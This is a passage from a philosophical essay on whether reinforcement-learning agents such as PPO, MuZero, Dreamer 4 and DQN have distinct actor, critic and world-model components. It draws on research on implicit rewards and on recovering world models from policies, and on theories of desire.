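Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward, which is positive for answers that training has made more likely. The standard model of human preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels and no separate reward model is needed. This is why the paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model".

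Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and the trained model gives them 73% and 27%. Their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The policy determines only the difference of 1, so the full rewards could be 2 and 1, or 102 and 101. We can therefore use the implicit reward to rank answers to one prompt, but not to tell whether the best answer to one prompt earns more than the worst answer to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* interprets the missing term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, as the soft value of the reference policy. As before, a critic would have to supply this term.

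The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. If the reference had already given the answers probabilities of 73% and 27%, the same trained model would have an implicit reward of zero for both. A researcher with the trained weights but not the reference couldn't calculate the implicit reward.

*From r to Q* (2024) extends the idea from whole answers to single tokens. In this setting, the next state is always the text so far plus the new token, and each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal action-value function. But the policy still doesn't determine the level of the action values, because adding 5 to all of them at one point in a text leaves the policy there unchanged. In the matching reward function, the reward is 5 lower for the token before that point and 5 higher for whichever token comes next.

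During training, the implicit reward plays part of the role of an evaluator, because the size of each update depends on how wrongly it ranks the two answers. The update gets a weight of 0.73 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 1, and 0.27 if it is lower by 1. Without this weight, training could make the language model degenerate. But people's preferences, not the implicit reward, determine which answer becomes more likely, and after training the model writes its answers without calculating the implicit reward.

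An evaluation derived from a policy can also be far better than the policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, its implicit reward picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model that used the same kind of network with a linear head. But when the team asked the first model to produce routes, none were correct.

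The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. If the reference model gives a correct route a probability of one in a trillion, tripling that probability raises the route's implicit reward noticeably but leaves the model almost certain to fail. So evaluation and choice can differ enormously in quality even when a formula derives one from the other. This is a good reason not to treat two components as the same just because one can be derived from the other.

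The two kinds of reward model also made different mistakes on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models relied more on exact wording and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but they did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An engineer who replaces a value-like head with a calculation from the policy may therefore get a different evaluator.

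### Recovering a world model from a policy

A policy can determine a set of predictions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this for agents that are competent at a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is a failure rate, whereas earlier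 it was the critic's error.

To find the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, an investigator gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Both options require going to $s$ and taking $a$, for example, ten times. The first option succeeds if $s'$ follows at most $k$ times, and the second if it follows more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one option.

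Suppose $p$ is 0.7. The chance that $s'$ follows at most six times is 35%, and the chance of at most seven times is 62%. An optimal agent will therefore choose "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7 onward. An investigator who sees only that the agent switches at 7 can work out that $p$ lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a full model of the environment.

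For imperfect agents the switch is less informative, and the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because each try has two sub-goals and the first action adds one. With $p = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Raising the failure rate to 50% at depth 201 only raises the bound to 0.06, so depth matters much more than reliability. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.003 at depth 201 and a 10% failure rate, three times the probability itself.

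The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next state, but whose policy would be optimal whatever the transition probability was, so we can't infer anything about the probability from the policy. An agent that only has to pick the most promising action for the next step needs to rank its actions, but it doesn't need to know their exact chances of success.

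Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

Others have since weakened the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly between actions, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that observe only part of the state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires competence only on average, as does *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), which recovers a partial model. Nayebi is more cautious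 about hidden states, because different hidden dynamics can look the same on every goal up to a given depth, so good performance doesn't reveal the dynamics without further assumptions. Nayebi does prove that the memory of such agents must distinguish histories whose futures differ in ways the goals test.

### Recovering a world model from action values

Letcher and colleagues start from action values instead. A critic's values satisfy the Bellman equation,

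$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s') + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning learns $Q$ from the environment, whereas P-learning keeps $Q$ fixed and searches for transition probabilities that satisfy the Bellman equation.

In the column world, for example, moving up from the middle square has an action value of 0.729 for an agent that always moves down. The next square's value, multiplied by 0.9, must equal 0.729, so the next square must be the top one, the only square with a value of 0.81. But if two squares had the same value, as they do in any maze where two squares are equally far from the goal, we could not use the equation to tell which one came next.

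Training on several goals removes most of this ambiguity, because squares that are equally far from one goal are usually at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' action values were only roughly right, but the recovered model was very accurate. A new policy trained only in that model made the arm reach a target speed almost as well as possible, even though the original goals were all positions.

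In a second task, driving a car up a hill, one agent had goals about position and the other had goals about speed. The models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. However, the errors the two models share might come partly from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

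### Is the recovered model there to be used?

These results are strong evidence about what information a policy contains. The procedure of Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as input and is the same for every agent and environment, so it can't have supplied the transition probabilities itself. It therefore avoids step four's problem of overly flexible maps.

Recovering a model from an agent's policy does not show that the agent has a component that predicts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The procedure would recover the same probabilities from an enormous table that listed a competent agent's action for every goal and history, although looking up an entry involves no prediction. The arm experiment does not show that the agent predicts either, because the investigators, not the original agent,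 used the recovered model to reach a target speed.

The information is also spread across the agent's responses to many goals. On any one occasion, the agent's activations need only determine the next action for the current goal. A world model that is a working part of the agent would have to produce a prediction when the agent needs it.

A defender could answer that no real network is large enough to store such a table, so a competent one must work out its actions from something like a model. This is plausible for large environments. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof that in some environments, a circuit for the dynamics can be exponentially smaller than one for the best action values. But the defender's argument is about compression and goes beyond the theorem. The title of the paper's conference version, Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025), suggests the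 stronger conclusion.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the chosen goals are unnatural. They point out that success at those goals is equivalent to modeling the individual transition probabilities. An agent that can reliably bet on how often a transition will occur already has most of what the theorem says it has. The goals are also numerous. Letcher and colleagues count around 100,000 for depth 50 in the 20-state environment, and the number grows with the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

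Harwood and colleagues instead consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. If all environments are equally likely at the outset, the agent's policy carries exactly $|S| \log_2 |A|$ bits of information about the environment, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The theorem remains valid, but the objection greatly narrows the range of agents it applies to. An agent trained to score well in one game may excel at it even though its policy determines very little about the game's dynamics.

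Two works on related questions draw the relevant distinction. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* discusses the hope of proving that any system that steers distant parts of the world very probably contains a world model and a search process, and notes that this would be "a structural rather than behavioral property". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that requiring a world model for reasoning "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". Whether a world model can be recovered from a policy is a behavioral property, and it concerns the information the system has.

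To show that an agent uses a model, an investigator has to change the supposed predictions inside the network and check that the agent's choices change to match. Richens and colleagues worry that such a test is circular, since an agent that responds correctly to these changes must already have a causal model. This may be a problem for an investigator trying to prove that the information exists, but it is much less of a problem if they already know it exists and want to find out whether the agent acts on it.

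### Value equivalence

An agent can also have a part labeled "model" that predicts little. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds a requirement that something downstream uses the predictions, for instance in planning. A model recovered from a policy meets the accuracy requirement but may well fail the use requirement. MuZero's dynamics function may do the reverse, since MuZero uses it in search but it may not approximate the transition probabilities closely enough.

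MuZero's training doesn't require its dynamics function to predict what the agent will observe. The training procedure runs the function forward for several steps along a recorded sequence of actions and compares the resulting rewards, values and policies with their targets. Any function that gets these right meets the training objective, even if its hidden states don't describe anything in the game.

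The theory behind this is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$, it gives the same answer as the real environment for

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k v(s_k)\right],$$

which is the reward over the next $k$ steps plus an estimate for the state where they end. A model that confuses two equally distant squares of a maze can pass this test for that maze's goal. The larger the set $\Pi$, the harder the test becomes. For planning with the model to be sure of finding the best policy, the model has to give the right values for all deterministic policies, including ones the agent has never tried.

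### What MuZero's model predicts

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close MuZero comes to this. The team trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so they could run any sequence of actions in the real environment and compare the discounted reward with the model's prediction.

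The model's predictions for the agent's own behavior were almost perfect a step or two ahead, and the errors grew steadily as the sequences got longer. The team then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents developed later. This pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the team looked five steps ahead there instead of ten.

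These errors matter for planning, because search is meant to find better actions than the ones the agent would have taken. He and colleagues tested this by removing the policy's guidance, so that the search explored all actions evenly, and by replacing the value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. This search worked with a perfect model, but with MuZero's own model it worked only to some degree in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. When the team restored the policy's guidance, search with MuZero's model improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than with a perfect model, and didn't improve on it in Breakout.

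The test was severe because training had run the model forward only five or ten steps at a time, while the free search relied on it for up to 16 steps in the pole task, 32 in Breakout and 128 in the landing task. Ordinary MuZero avoids such long predictions by using its value estimates. With those estimates, search gave the agents substantially better results than the policy alone throughout training. He and colleagues note that the value network may account for some of this improvement. They also caution that their results may not apply to agents whose models have additional training losses.

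He et al. suggest that the model may help mainly by representing values and policies more richly than a network like DQN's can. On this view, running the dynamics function is like adding layers to the actor and the critic. They offer this as speculation, but it fits the finding that the model is most accurate for actions the policy would already choose. The policy's guidance then also keeps the search away from actions that the model gets wrong.

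MuZero's model predicts the rewards that follow from familiar actions, but it is often wrong about actions the agent would not take. A defender could compare it to a driver who knows the usual routes well and the rest of the city poorly, yet still knows the city. However, a world model's role covers both kinds of action, and MuZero's model performs only part of it reliably. If an engineer retrained the policy, the actions on which the model is reliable would no longer match the agent's behavior until the model had learned from the new data. So the accuracy of MuZero's world model depends on its actor, even though the two have separate parameters.

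## Putting the tests together: verdicts on five agents

The five steps sometimes give conflicting results for the same agent. In DQN, the chosen action can change while the estimate for the state stays the same, which suggests two components. But a fixed rule determines the action from the action values, which suggests one.

The table applies all five steps to a PPO agent with a shared trunk, two heads and a joint loss; the single-network version of PPG; MuZero with its usual search; Dreamer 4; and DQN. Entries marked M rest on a published measurement, and those marked D are inferred from the agent's design.

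| Step | Two-headed PPO | Single-network PPG | MuZero | Dreamer 4 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing in the running agent | Trunk shared, heads separate (D) | Trunk shared, heads separate (D) | All three roles share an encoder; the dynamics function has its own parameters (D) | One transformer; the actor depends on the world model but not the reverse (D) | Everything shared; no actor parameters (D) |
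| 2. Signals that shaped the shared part | Actor's and critic's losses at once (D) | The two losses in alternation (D); plays almost as well as with two networks (M) | Reward, value and policy losses together (D) | Video prediction and imitation, then frozen (D) | One loss, for action values (D) |
| 3. Specialization | Separate trunks specialize (M); unknown inside a shared one | Unknown | Unknown | Video features already help the actor (M) | Only one kind of output to compare (D) |
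| 4. Separate change | Likely at the heads (D) | Likely at the heads (D) | Likely at the heads (D) | Play improved while the world model stayed frozen (M) | Action or state estimate can change alone, but only if an action value changes (D) |
| 5. One output derived from another | No (D) | No (D) | No (D); model reliable mainly for familiar actions (M) | No (D); a person can play inside the world model (M) | Policy follows from action values (D) |

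Most entries are inferences, and the row on specialization has the largest gaps. Garcin and colleagues studied only on-policy agents, which learn from the current policy's play, and deferred off-policy methods to future work. MuZero and DQN reuse stored play from earlier policies, so even the findings about separate trunks may not carry over to them.

### Rules for combining the criteria

The simplest rule is to use a single criterion. Sternberg's definition of a module does this by treating separate modifiability as both necessary and sufficient. Such a rule gives a clear verdict on every agent, but the verdict is wrong wherever the criterion is wrong. A PPO network with random weights would count as having an actor and a critic under separate modifiability, and the verdict under the structural criterion would depend on where the engineer split the network.

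A majority vote among the criteria would make the same mistake about the random network. Its heads lie on separate paths, their outputs can change independently, and neither output follows from the other, so it would meet three criteria for having two components. But these criteria aren't independent, because attaching two heads with different weights to a trunk almost always satisfies all three. Requiring all the criteria to agree instead would give no verdict on most agents, because there is so little evidence about specialization.

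It works better to use each criterion for the question it can answer, and to ask the questions in order:

1. Does something in the agent perform each role?
2. Do the mechanisms that perform the two roles share any learned parts? If not, the roles have separate realizers.
3. If they do share parts, does one output follow from the other by a rule built into the agent? If so, the roles have a single realizer.
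4. If there is no such rule, can each output change while the other stays the same, across the states the agent visits? If so, the realizers overlap but are distinct. If not, there is no good reason to count two.

The second question has to come early because in cases like the column of three squares, even two separate networks may have outputs that never vary independently. Agent C, whose value estimate is always twice its preference, gets a single realizer at the third question. Measurements of specialization don't decide any of the questions by themselves, but they help an investigator choose which changes to try at the fourth.

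For the first question, neuroscience offers a good model of evidence for a role. Textbooks give six criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter, a substance that carries signals between nerve cells, which Craver discusses in a chapter of *Functions*, a 2013 collection edited by Huneman. The sending cell must make the chemical, contain it, and release enough of it at the right moment. Applying it artificially must have the same effect on the receiving cell as natural release. Something must clear it away afterwards, and drugs known to mimic or block that transmitter must mimic or block its effects. None of the criteria concerns how the chemical came to be there.

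Similar tests could apply to a critic. Its output should track the rewards that follow and be used to calculate the temporal-difference error $\delta$. If an experimenter supplies the same number by hand, the actor should get the same update. Blocking the output should make learning worse. A random head fails because its output doesn't track later rewards. An exact copy of a trained critic would pass, even if it had no history of its own.

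The four questions then give these verdicts:

- **PPO and single-network PPG:** the actor and critic have overlapping but distinct realizers. This is provisional, because nobody has shown that the two outputs vary separately across the states such an agent visits.
- **MuZero:** the actor and critic get the same provisional verdict. The world model overlaps with both at the encoder and is otherwise distinct, though it performs only part of a world model's role.
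- **Dreamer 4:** the actor and critic again overlap. The world model is distinct from both of them, but neither can work without it.
- **DQN:** choosing and evaluating have a single realizer, and no part of the agent is a world model.

The verdict on DQN is the most secure because its rule of picking the action with the highest value holds for any weights. One could still define the actor as the network plus this rule and the critic as the network alone, which would make the critic part of the actor. The rule has no learned parameters, and whether it counts as a component depends on what one wants to explain.

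### Components for a purpose

Craver thinks this kind of dependence is unavoidable. He holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that investigators choose the phenomenon according to their interests. The NMDA receptor, a protein in the membranes of nerve cells, figures in accounts of memory, drug addiction, chronic pain and cell death, and each account includes a different set of parts. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, concludes that convention cannot be eliminated from decisions about where one mechanism ends and another begins.

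The 83,717-parameter agent from step one has the same flexibility. We can explain its moves after training using only the trunk and the policy head, which have 83,460 parameters, but to explain how it learned those moves we also need the value head, the rewards and the rule for computing $\delta$. Both explanations can be correct, even though only the second includes the critic.

Purposes also matter once an investigator has found two realizers. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examines the principle, often assumed by neuroscientists, that a supposed kind with two distinct realizers is really two kinds. The standard example is the patient H.M., who could no longer retain new facts or events after surgeons removed his hippocampus, but could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds.

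The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar evidence to argue that the self is an illusion. A disc looks larger when surrounded by small discs than by large ones, but people who reach for it still open their fingers by the right amount. The patient DF could not recognize shapes by sight, yet could post a letter through a slot. Conscious recognition and visually guided movement therefore seem to have separate mechanisms, and Ramachandran inferred that no single self controls both.

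Craver accepts the argument about memory but not the one about the self. Remembering is an activity, and we explain an activity by the parts that produce it, so separate sets of parts can be a reason to recognize two activities. A self, as people usually conceive of it, is an entity, like a frog, and we count a frog as one animal although it contains innumerable mechanisms. Separate mechanisms don't always imply different kinds of activity, either. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but both do the same kind of filtering. Likewise, an agent with two value heads that estimate the same return has two evaluators but only one kind of evaluating.

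Craver points out that the principle allows two kinds to share one realizer, and that it leaves open whether we should merge kinds when we discover that they do. So the verdict on DQN shows only that one mechanism both chooses and evaluates in this agent, not that choosing and evaluating are the same activity.

If interests help to draw the boundaries, the number of components can look arbitrary. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020) press a version of this objection in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*. Craver holds that functions depend on an observer's perspective, but also that mechanisms really are arranged in levels, with smaller mechanisms as parts of larger ones. Dewhurst and Isaac argue that these views are inconsistent, because investigators use functions to decide what the parts at each level are. For example, Galen thought the heart shunted clean blood past waste-carrying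 blood, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought the heart was a pump, so he looked for the work done by its muscles.

Dewhurst and Isaac leave two options, which are to find a more objective basis for functions or to accept something weaker than real levels. A theory of desire can't easily take the second, because if the number of components varies with the observer, the answer to whether an agent has one desire or two might vary too.

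Craver replies that the causal structure of the world "allows only some perspectives to fit". Investigators choose questions that interest them, but they have to answer them by experiment. Galen could ask how the heart filters blood, but asking didn't make its central wall a filter. Likewise, no change of interest could make agent C's value estimate vary independently of its preference.

This reply needs a reliable test of which parts are relevant to an activity. Craver proposed mutual manipulability, the rule from step four, as that test, but Baumgartner and Casini report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that it "received decisive criticism". In 2021, Craver and others proposed matched interlevel experiments as a replacement.

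There is also some circularity, which *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) describes in psychology. In one laboratory task, people cancel a movement when a signal appears. In another, they press a button on the opposite side from a stimulus. Psychologists take both to measure response inhibition, but the second may also involve deciding between responses. One way to check is to see whether the two tasks use the same brain mechanism. But to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, you already need some idea of which capacities the tasks involve.

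Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is "especially deadly". They expect researchers to revise their lists of capacities and mechanisms together, a little at a time. People who study artificial agents can do the same. They might begin by treating the value head's output as the measure of evaluation, find that the policy also carries a ranking of actions, and then distinguish between evaluating a situation and ranking the actions available in it.

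The objection is weaker when the purpose is to test a particular theory of desire, because the theory determines which mechanism to look for. For an action-based theory, it is the mechanism that produces actions, and for a reward-based theory, it is the mechanism behind the learning signal. The two theories may imply different boundaries in the same agent, but that is a disagreement about what desire is, and neither side can settle it by choosing a convenient way to count components.

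### When actor and critic disagree

A person can judge one option better and still choose another. A DQN agent can do something similar only when it takes random actions to explore, because otherwise it chooses the action it rates highest.

In agents with two heads, the heads can make contradictory predictions. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found many states in which AlphaZero's policy and value heads did so. The value function also generalized poorly, even though the policy was playing an optimal strategy. A modified method reduced the contradictions by up to 76%, so many of them probably came from how AlphaZero learned rather than from the shared trunk itself.

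These contradictions support the view that a shared network can have distinct realizers for choosing and evaluating, since a single quantity expressed on two scales couldn't contradict itself. They are weaker evidence of conflicting desires. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways training a shared trunk can go wrong. If the critic's loss dominates, the trunk may become good at predicting returns but poor at improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training. In both cases, the simplest explanation of a disagreement is that one component is performing poorly.

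Theories of desire would describe that failure differently. Suppose the critic greatly overestimates the value of a square that the actor avoids. A theory that locates desire in the critic implies that the agent wants to be in that square but doesn't act on that desire, while one that locates it in the actor implies that the agent has no such desire, just a mistaken prediction.

The disagreement also has different effects in different agents. In the column of three squares, suppose the critic has the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 but the actor still prefers to move up from the middle. Moving up gives $\delta = 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$, so training makes that move less likely. The same thing happens in a PPO agent while it learns, but once training stops, the disagreement has no further effect on the agent. MuZero's search uses both the policy and the value estimates, so a disagreement between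 them can still affect its next move after training.

### Counting desires

Suppose DQN's action values for left and right are 2 and 1. These values can count as a disposition to go left under an action-based theory of desire, and as a higher expectation of reward for going left under a theory based on expected reward. Treating these as two signs of desire, or as two desires, counts the same pair of numbers twice.

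An actor and a critic that are realized by some of the same parts of a network provide two different states to cite, but those states are not independent evidence. If the shared trunk represents a locked door as open, that one error may lead the actor to move the agent toward the door and the critic to predict a reward behind it.

Depending on the theory, components other than the actor and critic can also matter. In a 2014 version of Schroeder's theory, written with Nomy Arpaly, desire depends on how the reward system responds to a thing when the agent receives it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, instead identifies desire with the reward system's expectation that the thing will be rewarding. In a PPO agent, Arpaly and Schroeder's view locates desire in the reward and the learning signal, while Pober's seems to locate it in the critic.

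However, a critic fits Pober's theory only approximately, because it also gives high values to mere means, such as grinding the beans in Haas's coffee example. MuZero and Dreamer 4 also predict the immediate reward, which is closer to expecting a particular thing to be rewarding. On Pober's theory, the desire in these agents may therefore be in the reward predictor rather than the critic. MuZero's reward predictor is part of its dynamics function, so its desire would then be in the world model.

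In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada places an agent's aims outside all three learned components. On this view, the reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake, and learned values and policies are only ways of getting it. If the reward function gives more reward for cheese than for grapes, the agent may choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't do so knowingly and competently. If Sripada is right, sharing a trunk doesn't change where an agent's basic aims are.

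But the reward function of a PPO or DQN agent is usually in the game or the training code, not in the network, so a trained copy of the agent might contain none of its aims. Not everyone would count a reward function as a desire, either. Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as hunger, and a fixed reward function looks more like a drive.

### Deleting the value head

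Deleting the value head of a trained PPO, single-network PPG or Dreamer 4 agent would not change its action probabilities. In MuZero, it would remove estimates that the search relies on, though a MuZero agent that plays directly from its policy output would be unaffected. DQN has no separate value head, and deleting its action values would leave it unable to choose an action.

The PPO agent keeps all its desires on an action-based theory, but seems to lose them on Pober's theory because it no longer produces any expectation of reward. The trunk probably still contains most of the information the value head used, but containing that information isn't the same as expecting reward.

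Defenders of a theory based on learning signals have a harder choice. If a desire requires an active learning signal, the agent lost its desires when training stopped, before anyone deleted the value head. If it requires only the capacity to produce a learning signal when training resumes, deleting the value head removes at least part of that capacity. An engineer could restore it by training a new value head with 257 parameters. It would be surprising if an agent could lose and regain all its desires that way without any change in how it acts. Defenders could accept this result or put more weight on the reward and less on the critic.

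The training history matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the action-based theory on which a desire is a state with the function of producing actions, whether or not it disposes anyone to act. PPO's policy head plausibly has that function, because training preserved weights that led to better actions. DQN is less clear, because its loss rewards accurate action values. If functions come from training alone, the function of those values is to predict return. They have the function of producing actions only if the designers' decision to use them to choose actions also counts.

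### Evaluations that feed further processing

Butlin's 2026 slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, offer another way to distinguish between evaluative states, based on what the system does with them. He proposes that for an experience to feel good or bad, the state must pick out something current or imagined, such as a situation, and motivate an action that implies an evaluation of it. Approaching a thing, avoiding it, or learning to pursue it in future would all qualify. He adds, with a question mark, that the state is an input to further cognition rather than a direct cause of action. The state must also be conscious.

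By these standards, AlphaGo's value network is a better candidate than DQN. The value network evaluates possible future positions during play, and its evaluations change how likely the program is to make the moves that lead to them, without any reward or learning. DQN's action values are the end of its evaluation process, and Butlin thinks they are "more like feelings of motivation". He doesn't count feeling motivated to perform an action as a good or bad experience of that action. The comparison covers only some of the conditions, so it doesn't show that AlphaGo feels anything, and it isn't a test for desire.

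Butlin's contrast also holds for AlphaGo Zero, which merged AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks into one. AlphaGo Zero's value output still evaluates an imagined position, and the search still uses that evaluation to choose a move. The contrast depends on how the program uses its evaluations, and merging the networks changed only how it computes them.

But feeding further processing can't be the whole contrast between the merged network's two outputs, because AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities also feed the search. The outputs differ in that one evaluates a position and the other favors a move. If the program played its most probable move without searching, its value output would affect nothing, even with the same weights.

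During training, DQN also uses the highest action value in the next state to update its estimate for the current one. Butlin allows a learning update to count as a way of motivating action, so his description of action values as end products fits a trained DQN better than one in training. A PPO agent's value estimates likewise feed further processing only during training. An agent's evaluations can therefore stop feeding further processing when training ends, even if its number of components stays the same.

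### Ascribing desire to the whole agent

All these difficulties come from trying to find a desire in one part of an agent. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) argues that to desire something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern, rather than to have a certain stored representation or a neural structure for reward and learning. On this view, the whole agent has the desire, and a shared trunk is just part of what explains the pattern.

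Craver's distinction between entities and activities makes this more plausible. H.M. lost one kind of memory but remained a single person, and an agent whose actor and critic are separable can still be a single agent. Ascribing desire to the whole agent also allows for important differences between agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. MuZero with search might therefore have a form of agency that DQN lacks, regardless of how their trunks are structured.

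However, it isn't always obvious what counts as the whole agent. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a system made up of a desire-driven agent and a process that keeps adjusting the agent's desires to match a reward function. The whole system maximizes reward, but only the agent within it is driven by desires. There is a similar ambiguity with PPO, where "the agent" might mean the trained network alone or the network together with its rewards and training algorithm. Only the larger system continues to learn, so the two may have different dispositions.

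Some theories also make an agent's desires depend on its parts. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that builds on the work of Daniel Dennett and Terrence Deacon, proposes that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler desires. Systems such as AlphaGo seem to lack these simpler desires. Under that proposal, an agent that behaves as if it wants to win would actually want to win only if its parts had simple desires of their own, and a value head that computes a weighted sum seems unlikely to have any.

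DQN is a useful test for theories of desire because how it works is well understood. The abstract of Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI*, available on PhilPeople, suggests using cases from AI to evaluate proposed conditions for desire. A theory that requires an evaluation and a separate motivation to act on it implies that DQN has no desires. A dispositional theory might allow that DQN has some, if its behavior is varied enough. Defenders of the two theories can agree on every fact about DQN's network, so their disagreement has to be about whether desire requires that separation.
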